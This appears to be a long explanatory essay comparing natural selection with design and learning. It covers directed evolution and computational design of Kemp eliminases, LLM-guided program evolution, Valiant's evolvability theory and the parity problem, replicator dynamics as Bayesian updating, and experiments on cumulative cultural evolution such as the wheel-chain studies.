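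A human designer could also be faster at producing things that natural selection never favoured. The Kemp elimination, a reaction that removes a proton from a carbon atom in a synthetic molecule, has no role in any known organism. *De novo active sites for resurrected Precambrian enzymes* mentions a screen of about 4,300 clones that found only two enzymes able to speed it up, apparently by accident. It attributes this scarcity to a lack of selective pressure, since albumin, a blood protein, can catalyse the reaction although it did not evolve to do so. In such cases the designer does what evolution did not, but this doesn't show which is better at searching, because there was no selection for the result.

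In either case, the hour comes after years of education and centuries of other people's research. It is also hard to tell what evolution cannot do. Yudkowsky counts three times that the freely rotating wheel evolved, including the flagellum that bacteria use to swim, even though such a wheel seems like something evolution couldn't produce.

### An evolved antenna

Engineers often mix the two kinds of search. NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how a team designed radio antennas for three small satellites launched on 22 March 2006. The team used two evolutionary algorithms, with different ways of encoding a shape and different measures of fitness, and built the best antenna from each. When the mission's requirements changed during testing, the team needed only minimal changes to the algorithms to evolve a new design. According to a popular account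 by the law and biology professor Owen Jones, the evolved antenna had a stronger signal, a greater range and lower energy use than a version designed by people, and took less time to develop.

A comparison with one human design is weak evidence, and people also wrote the algorithms and set the goals. The antenna case is more useful for showing that random mutation, which usually goes with real-world testing, can also work when the designs are tested on a computer. Natural selection is slow in large part because each variant has to be tested in the life of a real organism. The antenna team avoided that delay without any insight into which changes would help.

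The antenna task also suited a genetic algorithm. In a comment below his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that genetic algorithms can compete with people at fitting a single deformable shape to many criteria at once. The antenna, a bent wire, fits that description well. He thought such algorithms were very bad at designing anything much larger, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

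### Laboratory evolution and rational design of enzymes

Protein engineers have tried both selection and design on the same problem. In directed evolution, they mutate a gene at random, screen the resulting proteins, keep the best and repeat. In rational design, they calculate which protein should work. The Kemp elimination is a popular test reaction because no natural enzyme evolved to catalyse it.

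For years, human designers supplied a starting enzyme and blind search made most of the improvements. *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering*, a 2012 review, reports that only eight of 59 early designs showed any activity. One of them became over 2,000 times more efficient after some stabilising changes and 16 rounds of directed evolution.

Patsch and colleagues later measured how much a little foresight helps. They started from the original HG3, a designed enzyme that others had already improved through 17 rounds of mutation and screening. To choose which variants to test, they calculated whether each of HG3's 5,757 possible single changes would make the protein less stable. They did not try to predict which changes would help, which is much harder. In each round they tested about 1,800 variants, or about 30% of the total, and combined the best changes. After five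 rounds, their enzyme was as efficient as the one produced by the earlier 17 rounds.

| Enzyme | How researchers obtained it | Catalytic efficiency (M⁻¹ s⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|
| HG3 | Computer design | 410 |
| HG3.17 | HG3 after 17 rounds of mutation and screening | 150,000 |
| HG3.R5 | HG3 after 5 rounds without most destabilising changes | 170,000 |
| Des27.7 | Computer design, 91 proteins tested | 12,700 |
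| Later version of Des27.7 | One more designed change | over 100,000 |

The filter cannot account for all of the saving. Discarding 70% of the candidates raises the share of good ones by a factor of 3.3 at most, and Patsch and colleagues also had better methods for making genes to order and for combining improvements. However, both experiments started from the same enzyme, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons available. *Ensemble-based enzyme design can recapitulate the effects of laboratory directed evolution* reports that a key change at position 50 took two steps in the older experiment. It took one step in the newer experiment and was the only mutation that the two final enzymes had in common. Two hybrids of these enzymes were at least 30 times less efficient than either, so the mutations in each enzyme evidently work together.

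The last two rows of the table come from work published in 2025. In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, Listov, Vos and colleagues assembled thousands of protein backbones in a computer, generated millions of designs and filtered them by calculated stability and fit. They made 73 of these proteins, and three worked. They then calculated improvements to the best two and made 18 more. Patsch and colleagues tested roughly a hundred times as many variants in the laboratory. Most of the failures in the newer work happened in the computer, as they would for a Popperian creature. But Listov and colleagues built their backbones from fragments of natural proteins, so their method relied on a great deal that natural selection had already found.

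Models also help when positions in a protein interact. In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, researchers chose the amino acids at five interdependent positions of an enzyme, which allow 3.2 million combinations. After each round of testing, a statistical model used the results to suggest the next variants to test. In three rounds, the yield of the desired product rose from 12% to 93%. *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning* reports that a model found the rare good variants in an existing set of about 260,000 after training on a few hundred.

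### Evolution with informed mutations

Since Lehman and colleagues' experiment, many systems have combined selection with changes proposed by a language model. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) describes these changes as learned proposals rather than blind perturbations. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. A language model generates changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and a database keeps good versions as material for further changes. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems. *The Little Scientist* (2026) notes that it can also evolve whole codebases. These are far beyond the size at which Yudkowsky expected blind genetic algorithms to fail.

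We can't tell from these successes how much the informed mutations contribute, because they include no runs with random ones. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) reports such a comparison for a system that evolves formulas to fit data. One test replaced the language model's changes with random substitution of parts of the formula. Accuracy was worse, both on data like the training data and on data outside that range. Alternating between the two kinds of mutation was also worse than using the language model alone. The test covered two datasets and averaged results over five runs.

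Some newer systems keep very little of the evolutionary method. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, at a cost of $28. Its system keeps only the current best program, rather than a population of competing programs, and makes one request to a language model per step. AgentDiscover lets an AI agent decide how to conduct the search, whereas AlphaEvolve follows a fixed procedure that people designed. All of these systems still rely on an automatic check to reject bad proposals, so informed variation has not removed the need for selection.

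### Where blind search still wins

An informed proposal usually takes more resources than a random one. If a proposal takes an amount r of some resource, such as time, and succeeds with probability p, each success takes r/p on average. A proposal that takes ten times as much must therefore be more than ten times as likely to succeed to be more efficient. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives figures from software testing, where developers insert artificial bugs to see whether their tests detect them. A language model took 7 to 12 times as long per bug as a simple rule-based program, but so many more of its bugs were usable that it took less time per usable bug. When a trial takes almost no resources, as with bacteria in a flask, random proposals can be more efficient. Blind trials can also run at the same time, whereas a designer who learns from each failure has to wait for each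 result. *The Little Scientist* also points out this trade-off.

Sometimes nobody knows enough to make an informed proposal. *Directed evolution of hydrocarbon-producing enzymes* points out that random mutation works without any information about an enzyme's structure or mechanism, as long as researchers can measure the activity they want. *Therapeutic peptides and proteins*, a 2026 review, adds that directed evolution often finds solutions that rational prediction would have missed. Lehman and colleagues likewise expected random mutation to keep an advantage over a language model used alone when the desired programs are very unlike those the model learned from.

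Knowledge can also narrow a search too much. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change for 300 steps, and repeated this with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the runs, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a program structure that had already appeared, often in short loops. Random mutation did not converge in this way. Because the experiment had no selection, it doesn't show which method finds better programs. But the convergence explains why many systems that use language models to mutate programs, including Lehman and colleagues' original one, have mechanisms to keep their populations diverse.

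The better approach to a new problem therefore depends partly on its fitness landscape, which designers seldom know in advance. Towers, James and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-free landscape inference for directed evolution*, propose estimating how rugged the landscape is from measurements of a mutating population, without sequencing any genes, and using the estimate to choose a selection strategy.

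## Are there problems that a learner can solve and natural selection cannot?

Most of a human designer's advantages over natural selection come from speed. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked the more basic question of whether a learner could acquire useful mechanisms that selection could not produce in any realistic time, even with a large population. In *Evolvability* (2009), he answers it by treating natural selection as a restricted kind of learning from examples.

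### Valiant's model

Valiant considers mechanisms that respond to combinations of conditions. A cell, for example, may do best to make a certain protein only when certain other proteins are present. With n conditions, each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each has a best response. The complete list of best responses is the ideal function, f. The organism has a function of its own, r, which may differ from f. If +1 and −1 stand for the two possible responses, the organism's performance is

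Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where x is a combination of conditions and D(x) is how often it occurs. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

In the model, the representation is the set of functions that the organism's genes can encode. The mutation procedure produces a limited number of variants of the current function. Selection then compares their average performance over a limited number of experiences. If some variants beat the current function by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. If none does, the next generation has a function that performs about as well as the current one.

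A class of functions is evolvable if this process almost always comes as close as desired to the ideal function, whichever function in the class is ideal and wherever the process starts. The population, the number of generations and the number of experiences may grow only as a fixed power of n and of the accuracy required. This rules out methods such as trying every function, which take exponentially more resources as n grows.

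Suppose the cell should make its protein only when proteins 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and each of those three is present half the time, independently of the others.

| When the cell makes the protein | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Always | 12.5% |
| When protein 4 is present | 50% |
| When protein 1 is present | 62.5% |
| When proteins 1 and 2 are present | 87.5% |
| When proteins 1, 2, 3 and 4 are present | 93.75% |
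| When proteins 1, 2 and 3 are present | 100% |

Selection can climb this slope one step at a time. It may first add protein 4, which is irrelevant, because almost any restriction is better than none. Dropping protein 4 later raises the score again. Valiant proved that rules of this kind, which require several conditions to be present together, are evolvable when all combinations are equally common.

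### Learning from examples and learning from averages

In 1984, Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard definition of learning from examples. The learner receives random examples, each pairing a combination of conditions with the right response. With high probability and in a feasible time, it must produce a rule that is right in nearly all further cases.

Michael Kearns later defined a more restricted kind of learning, called statistical query learning, in which the learner never sees individual examples and can only ask for averages. The learner could ask, for example, how often the right response is "yes" when conditions 3 and 7 are both present, and would receive an answer that is correct to within a small margin. In an even more restricted version, the learner can only propose a rule and find out roughly how well it agrees with the right responses.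 Computer scientists call these questions correlational statistical queries.

Selection in Valiant's model has only this last kind of information. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if a learner can learn it from correlational queries. Reyzin (2020) outlines the proof in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. A learner can imitate selection by asking how well each variant performs, so any evolvable class can be learned this way. To prove the converse, Feldman first showed that the learner only needs to ask whether a rule's performance exceeds some threshold. He then designed mutations so that the answer determines which variant survives, and evolution carries out the learning algorithm step by step.

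### A rule that selection cannot find

Parity is the standard example of a function that a PAC learner can learn and selection cannot. Suppose there are 20 switches and a lamp, and the lamp is on whenever an odd number of the switches in some hidden subset are on. The other switches do nothing. An organism benefits from predicting whether the lamp is on from the positions of the switches. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible subsets.

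If the hidden subset consists of switches 1, 3 and 4, and the organism's rule uses only 1 and 3, the prediction is right when switch 4 is off and wrong when it is on. The organism is therefore right half the time, which is no better than guessing. The same is true of any rule that uses the wrong subset, because its predictions are right only when an even number of the switches that belong to just one of the two subsets are on, which happens in exactly half of all combinations. A rule that is missing one switch scores the same as a rule with every switch wrong, so selection cannot favour one parity rule over another until the exact rule appears.

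Other kinds of rule don't solve the problem. The squares of any rule's correlations with the million parity rules add up to 1, so at most 100 of those correlations can be 0.1 or stronger, whether positive or negative. A test that finds no correlation of that size excludes at most 100 possibilities, so finding the subset could take about 10,000 such tests. More sensitive tests exclude more possibilities, but detecting a correlation of size c takes on the order of 1/c² experiences. Either way, the total is around a million experiences, and it doubles with each additional switch.

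A learner who keeps the individual examples can do far better. Let aᵢ be 1 if switch i belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter. With three switches, three examples could be:

| Switches on | Lamp | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | on | a₁ + a₂ is odd |
| 2 and 3 | on | a₂ + a₃ is odd |
| 1, 2 and 3 | off | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ is even |

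Comparing the first and third equations gives a₃ = 1. The second then gives a₂ = 0 and the first gives a₁ = 1, so the subset is switches 1 and 3. With 20 switches, the same method, Gaussian elimination, needs 20 independent examples. Random examples sometimes add no new information, so it needs about 22 on average. This is close to the minimum, because each example supplies at most one bit and identifying one of 2²⁰ subsets takes 20 bits.

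At this size, selection could still succeed by luck, because a million organisms with random rules would probably include one with the right rule, as in Hinton and Nowlan's puzzle. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ subsets, so success by luck is unlikely, but Gaussian elimination needs only about 102 random examples to find the right one.

### Do people have this advantage without mathematics?

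Nobody is born knowing Gaussian elimination. Someone who didn't know it and watched 22 random settings of the switches would have to combine about 20 equations in their head, which hardly anyone could do. When a person can only watch, the learner's advantage therefore comes mainly from mathematics and from the paper or computer used for the bookkeeping.

A person who is allowed to flip the switches can find the subset without mathematics. Flipping a switch in the subset always changes the lamp, and flipping any other switch never does, so 20 flips reveal the whole subset. People do something similar when they move into a house where two switches control one lamp. The method works because they can choose a test, hold everything else constant and remember the result. Selection in Valiant's model compares only averages over many settings, so it cannot detect the effect of a single flip.

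Errors make the problem much harder for the person who only watches. If one lamp reading in ten is wrong, 20 examples have only a 12% chance of containing no mistake, and a single mistake can lead Gaussian elimination to the wrong subset. Reyzin reports a widespread belief that no efficient method exists for learning parities from noisy examples, and cryptographers have proposed codes that depend on this difficulty. The person who flips switches can repeat each flip a few times and use the majority reading.

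Most computer learning methods also fail on parity. Reyzin lists many that have versions using only statistical queries, including simulated annealing and gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The few known exceptions include Gaussian elimination and hashing. The important difference is therefore between methods that rely on averages and methods that use the details of single cases. People use both. Much of what they learn gradually, such as which clouds bring rain, probably depends on averages, and there is no reason to expect that kind of learning to find parities either.

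### Selection as Bayesian updating

Although selection works only with averages, it can use evidence very efficiently when the right variant already exists. Bayes' rule describes how to revise the probabilities of competing hypotheses. It multiplies each hypothesis's old probability, the prior, by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The simplest equation for natural selection, the replicator equation, does the same with types of organism:

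new share of type i = old share × (fitness of type i / mean fitness)

Shalizi (2009, *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*) and Harper (2009, *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*) noticed the match independently. Harper's version follows.

| Bayesian inference | Natural selection |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of a hypothesis | Current share of a type |
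| Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Fitness of the type |
| Overall probability of the evidence | Mean fitness |
| Revised probability of the hypothesis | Share of the type in the next generation |

Suppose 20% of the coins in a box land heads 60% of the time and the others 30% of the time. If a coin drawn at random lands heads, the probability that it is of the first kind rises from 20% to one third. By the same arithmetic, if 20% of the beetles in a wood are dark, and 60% of dark beetles but only 30% of light ones survive to breed, a third of the next generation will be dark.

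Selection of this kind could even solve the parity problem. A population could start with one organism for each of the 1,048,576 parity rules. In each generation, all of them would face the same setting of the switches, and those that predicted the lamp wrongly would die. Each generation would remove about half of the remaining wrong rules on average, so only the right one would be left after about 22 generations, the same as the number of examples that algebra needs. However, algebra can store half a million remaining rules as a short list of equations, whereas the population needs an organism for each. With 100 switches, it would need about 10³⁰ organisms.

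The match between the two equations has limits. Shalizi points out that Bayesian updating corresponds to selection "without variation". It changes the weights of existing hypotheses but never adds new ones, so it leaves out the origin of new types, where a designer's foresight matters most. Harper notes that Bayes' rule is only a special case of the replicator equation, because a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are. In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, a Hawk has fewer offspring as Hawks become more common. The Bayesian equivalent would be a hypothesis that fit the evidence less well the more probable people thought it was.

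Harper also stresses that the equation needs no biological assumptions. It describes any quantity whose parts grow in proportion to their success, including money divided among several investments and left to grow. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) reports that other researchers have shown that the same dynamics describe individuals learning by trial and error. The shared mathematics is good evidence that selection and some learning work alike, but it also describes many processes that nobody would call learning.

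### Can evolution generalise from its past?

Watson and Szathmáry make a stronger case for selection as a learner in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), arguing that past selection can bias which new variants evolution produces. The mechanism is development, the process by which an embryo grows into an adult. Genes switch each other on and off during development, so a mutation in one gene can change several traits. If selection has often favoured two traits together, it tends to strengthen the links between their genes, which makes later mutations more likely to produce both traits at once. Watson and colleagues showed in 2014 that, in a model, these links evolve in the same way as the connections of a neural network that learns which features go together.

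Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, used simulations to test whether this could prepare a lineage for environments it had never met. Their organism resembles an insect with four body parts, each described by four on-off features. Of the 16 possible forms of each part, only two are ever useful, such as wings present and wings absent. The researchers chose eight bodies built from useful parts as the targets, but let the organism evolve towards only three, switching between them at regular intervals.

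The program follows a single genotype representing the population average, and it keeps a mutation only if it raises fitness in the current environment. Some mutations change the initial activity of the genes, and others change the links between genes but have much smaller effects. To find out what the evolved links had stored, the researchers froze them, started development from 5,000 random patterns of gene activity, and counted the adult bodies that resulted.

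| Conditions during evolution | Bodies that development tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise that matches none of the three targets |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | The first target only |
| Target changes every 2 million generations | The first two targets |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three new ones |
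| Target changes every 20,000 generations, and links reduce fitness in proportion to their strength | All eight targets, including the five new ones |

No rate of change was enough by itself to produce all eight. With a change every 20,000 generations and no penalty on links, development became better at producing both old and new targets, then worse at producing the new ones as it specialised in the old. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, and they reduce it by adding noise to the examples or penalising complicated models. Kouvaris and colleagues found that both remedies had counterparts in evolution. Random variation in the targets delayed the overfitting. A penalty on the square of each link's strength, which makes links weak, kept it from getting worse. A penalty on the strength itself, which removes unnecessary links, worked best because it kept the links within each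 body part and dropped accidental associations between parts.

There are 65,536 possible bodies, but the network with few links produced only about 16, the eight targets and their exact opposites. A random change in early gene activity therefore had about a one in 16 chance of producing any particular new target, instead of one in 65,536. When the researchers froze the links and let the initial gene activity evolve again, this network could reach all eight targets and generally did so faster. Networks that had evolved without a cost on links, with noise, or with the cost that only weakened links could not reach every target.

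The simulation shows that selection can generalise without foresight, since links spread only because they help, or cost less, in the current environment. But the test was favourable. The new targets were made entirely of familiar parts, and the researchers used the amounts of noise and cost that worked best. When the cost was too high, the organism learned nothing useful about its targets. The program also kept every improvement, however small, and a single mutation changed a link's strength by at most about 0.00003. In a real population, chance would outweigh many advantages that small.

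Variation is blind when new variants arise without regard to whether they will help. The simulated organism's variation is only partly blind, because its mutations don't respond to the present environment, but past environments have shaped the range of bodies they produce. This gives the lineage something like a learner's prior, which can also be wrong. If the next environment required a third form of wing, the network that produced only two would do worse than one with no bias. Experience can also mislead a human designer, but a designer can read the new requirements and change the design before building anything, which nothing in the simulation can do.

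Biased development does not remove the obstacle in the parity problem either. Valiant's theorem holds for any efficient mutation procedure, including one that past selection has shaped. Experience with earlier subsets of switches does not help if the new subset has nothing in common with them.

*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) argues that gene networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems may be able to store patterns and generalise from them without natural selection. If so, selection would in some cases preserve adaptations that another process had found.

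### How well does the model fit real organisms?

Valiant's negative result holds even though his model allows evolution any efficient mutation procedure and any efficient way of encoding functions, whereas real mutations are mostly copying errors. Recombination does not remove the limit. Reyzin describes a 2011 proof by Varun Kanade that recombination can reduce the number of generations by letting a population run many tests in parallel, but a single learner could make the same queries one after another. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends Feldman's equivalence to ideal functions that gradually change.

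For the same reason, the positive results are weaker evidence about nature. Feldman's proof shows that a suitable mutation procedure exists for every class that correlational queries can learn, but not that any genome has one. His general method also relies on selection allowing small drops in performance along the way, which he calls somewhat unnatural.

The model's right-or-wrong scoring is probably too strict. Feldman (2018), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, proves that with such scoring, evolution cannot learn even rules that require several conditions together for every possible mix of conditions, because some mixes hide which conditions matter. He adds that most genes can produce varying amounts of protein, so a partly right response may bring part of the benefit. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, evolution can learn everything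 that can be learned from general statistical queries. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, shows that when the mix of conditions is fixed, evolution can learn all of this without performance ever falling. It still cannot learn parities, because they take exponentially many statistical queries of any kind.

It is harder to say how often organisms face problems like parity. Valiant acknowledges that large parity rules look biologically unnatural and says his theory predicts this, since selection could not have produced mechanisms that depend on finding them. The prediction is hard to test because such rules would also be absent if organisms had no use for them.

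Selection can also build in stages a mechanism that it cannot find in a single step. For example, the parity of two switches combines two simple rules, that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on. If computing this parity benefits an organism, selection can produce a mechanism that does so, and a later stage can combine its output with a third switch. Nineteen such stages give the parity of 20 switches. Valiant thinks that most complex mechanisms evolved through such a series, but every stage must itself be useful, and the intermediate stages are not useful if only the complete rule is rewarded, as with the lamp.

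The functions in the model also have no memory, so the theorem does not apply to organisms that learn during their lives. A genome that encodes the habit of flipping one switch at a time and remembering the result would do well whichever subset was hidden. Selection could favour that habit over many generations without having to find a particular subset, even if the subset changed every generation.

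## How much of human achievement comes from selection among ideas?

Someone who finds out which switches control a lamp has gained knowledge that natural selection might never produce, but it disappears when they die unless someone else has learned it. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky gives this as the reason that animal brains had so little lasting effect on the world. A gene pool changes far more slowly than an animal learns, but it keeps its improvements.

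How much knowledge accumulates depends heavily on the share that survives from one generation to the next. If each generation makes 100 useful discoveries and retains a fraction f of what the previous generation knew, total knowledge eventually levels off at 100/(1 − f) discoveries.

| Share retained | Discoveries known in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 |

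If the share of knowledge each generation passes on rises from zero to 50%, the most a species can accumulate only doubles, but a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A species can therefore copy a good deal and still accumulate very little. At 99%, it takes about 70 generations to get halfway to the maximum. This calculation ignores how old discoveries help people make new ones.

Researchers disagree about whether cumulative culture improves mostly because people reason about what would work or mostly because they copy what has already worked, much as natural selection keeps good variants with no understanding involved.

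### Culture or individual ability?

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich emphasise copying. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, they argue that even the simplest foraging societies depend on tools that an individual could not normally invent. "People don't invent complex tools, populations do," they write. They compare such tools to birds' nests and termite mounds, whose builders also benefit from designs they do not understand. The big difference, in their view, is that cultural evolution is much faster.

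Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* supports this with stories of stranded explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned that they could eat nardoo, a fern, but apparently not how to prepare it to remove a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts of it and wasted away. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Intelligent adults whose lives depended on it could not work out in weeks what local people had known for generations. But the story doesn't show how the Yandruwandha's ancestors found the method, and they may have done a good deal of reasoning.

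Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby hold that natural selection gave people an unusual ability to reason about causes, and that this ability produced their technology. Osiurak and Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* that most accounts of cumulative culture concentrate on social skills, such as imitation and teaching, and neglect technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will behave. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015) describes an experiment in which people with no experience of basket-making planned and built baskets, and those working alone improved their designs over repeated attempts. Baskets are fairly simple, however, and the paper accepts that people are less likely to work out how to make an object if its construction is hard to understand.

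Comparisons with other apes give some support to both sides. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees each got around 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. This suggests that young children's main advantage is learning from others. But adults reason about physical causes far better than any ape, and tests on two-year-olds can't show how much of that ability comes from later brain growth and how much from what other people teach them.

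Lewis Dean and colleagues studied accumulation more directly in 2012, using a puzzle box with three stages that built on each other and gave better rewards at each stage. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children who got furthest had received more teaching and imitated more. This fits the cultural view, although quick learners may also be better at imitation.

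### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether a device can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same. They asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll one metre down a slope as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which made 20,736 possible wheels. The fastest wheel is a compromise between placing the weights close to the axle, which makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them far out on the top and right-hand spokes, which gives it a better push at the start.

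The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and all but the first saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards they predicted which wheel was faster in each of ten pairs. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains closed more than 70% of the gap between the first student's average and the maximum. The average prediction score went from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 3.33.

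Students in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, while 32 received one that covered a single factor. Compared with other students, those 32 understood that factor better and the other factor worse, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

However, the students did not choose wheels blindly. They tended to put the centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, which was generally a good idea. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin pointed out that imperfect understanding is still understanding. "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques," he said.

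François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon noticed that every question on the test allowed the answer "no difference", which was never correct. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common might choose it a third of the time and lose those points. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the team built its own wheel and wrote two 24-question tests without that answer. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

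Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. They kept the ten pairs of wheels, removed the "no difference" answer, and scored each person's written theory from 0 to 4. People with faster wheels wrote better theories but did no better on the pairs. Theory scores rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the pairs test does not measure what people learn by building wheels. However, later theories may have scored higher partly because people copied earlier ones, since everyone after the first person in a chain read the previous person's theory.

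The later experiments cast doubt on the finding that understanding did not improve, but people still improved the wheel while understanding it poorly. Most of the Lille students' theories were incomplete or wrong, yet their wheels came close to the maximum speed. It is uncertain how far this applies to real technology. A wheel with two relevant factors is much easier to understand than a bow, but it is also much easier to improve by luck. Each chain tried 25 wheels, and the best of 25 random wheels would on average be in the top 4%.

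### Copying without selection

Copying a tool can require reasoning, because a learner often sees the finished object and has to work out how to make it. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* contrasts blind copying with such reconstruction, which can lead different people to the same good solution. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, reports that people use brain areas involved in technical reasoning even when they only watch someone else make a tool.

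*Culture without copying or selection* argues that reconstruction can also keep traditions stable, even if nobody copies accurately or chooses between versions. Suppose a knife has a 20 cm handle, but 10 cm would fit the hand best. Each learner sees the previous handle and makes one halfway between that length and the length that feels right. The first learner's handle is 15 cm long, the second's is 12.5 cm, and the fifth's is 10.3 cm, close to the best length, although nobody compared several handles and kept the best one. An observer who saw only the improvement could mistake this for selection among ideas.

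### Does culture change faster than bodies?

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The unit was the darwin:

rate = |ln(x₂/x₁)| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. If the average size of arrowheads increases from 40 to 44 mm in a century, the rate of change is 953 darwins.

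Rates measured over short periods are usually higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out over longer periods, as they did in the fruit flies in Pennsylvania. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the sets over the same interval.

| Interval | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
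| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Culture was also faster when he measured change per generation, counting 20 years as a human generation. He expected this because people can alter a tool on purpose before passing it on, and because ideas spread between unrelated people. But culture sometimes changes slowly. Japanese swordsmiths, for example, followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they analysed 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 articles from a medical journal, with each collection covering about 50 or 60 years. They found that features such as loud guitars, engine power and the subjects of novels changed about as fast as the bodies of Darwin's finches, two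 species of moth and a snail.

The two results are compatible. Biologists had studied these animals hoping to see them evolve within decades, so Lambert's team compared culture with some of the fastest evolution known in the wild. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected that the animals have generations of about a year, and that culture should be compared with a species that breeds as slowly as humans. Leroi replied that a year is also roughly how long one song takes to inspire another. He agreed that even the slowest of these cultural objects changes faster than human biology. His team had no suitable data on computers, which he expected to evolve much faster than animals.

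Both studies measured change rather than improvement. A pipe stem can get thicker without getting better, and guitar rock can go out of fashion and come back. The rates show that culture can change quickly enough to account for modern technology, but not whether selection or reasoning produced it.

### Is all discovery blind?

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave selection a much larger role, arguing in a 1960 paper that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention, whether it comes from evolution, animal learning or science. The process needs a source of variants, a consistent way of choosing among them, and a way of keeping the chosen ones. Campbell called a search blind if right answers were no more likely to come up than wrong ones, so a blind search doesn't have to be random. It can follow a fixed order, as when a ship's radar sweeps the horizon or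 someone flips 20 switches in turn to see which ones affect a lamp.

Other psychologists, including Robert Sternberg in 1998, objected that human variation is guided. Creative people choose directions that look promising, and designers use mental models to reject most bad ideas before building anything. Campbell had anticipated this objection. He held that such shortcuts contain knowledge from earlier blind search, and that anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge must search blindly again.

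Suppose someone has forgotten a four-digit code but remembers that it is a year from 1900 to 1999. This cuts 10,000 possibilities to 100. Finding the code takes 13.3 bits of information, half from memory and half from trial and error. The proportions can be very different in other cases. In the enzyme experiment by Patsch and colleagues, calculation ruled out about 70% of the possible single mutations, which is worth only 1.7 bits per mutation. Laboratory tests had to find the good ones among the rest.

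Deduction is harder to reconcile with Campbell's view. Someone who uses algebra to find which switches control a lamp never has to try a wrong answer. Campbell could reply that people discovered algebra by trial and error, and that natural selection built their brains in the same way. But that reply makes his claim almost impossible to test, because any method that works without trial and error could have come from earlier trial and error.

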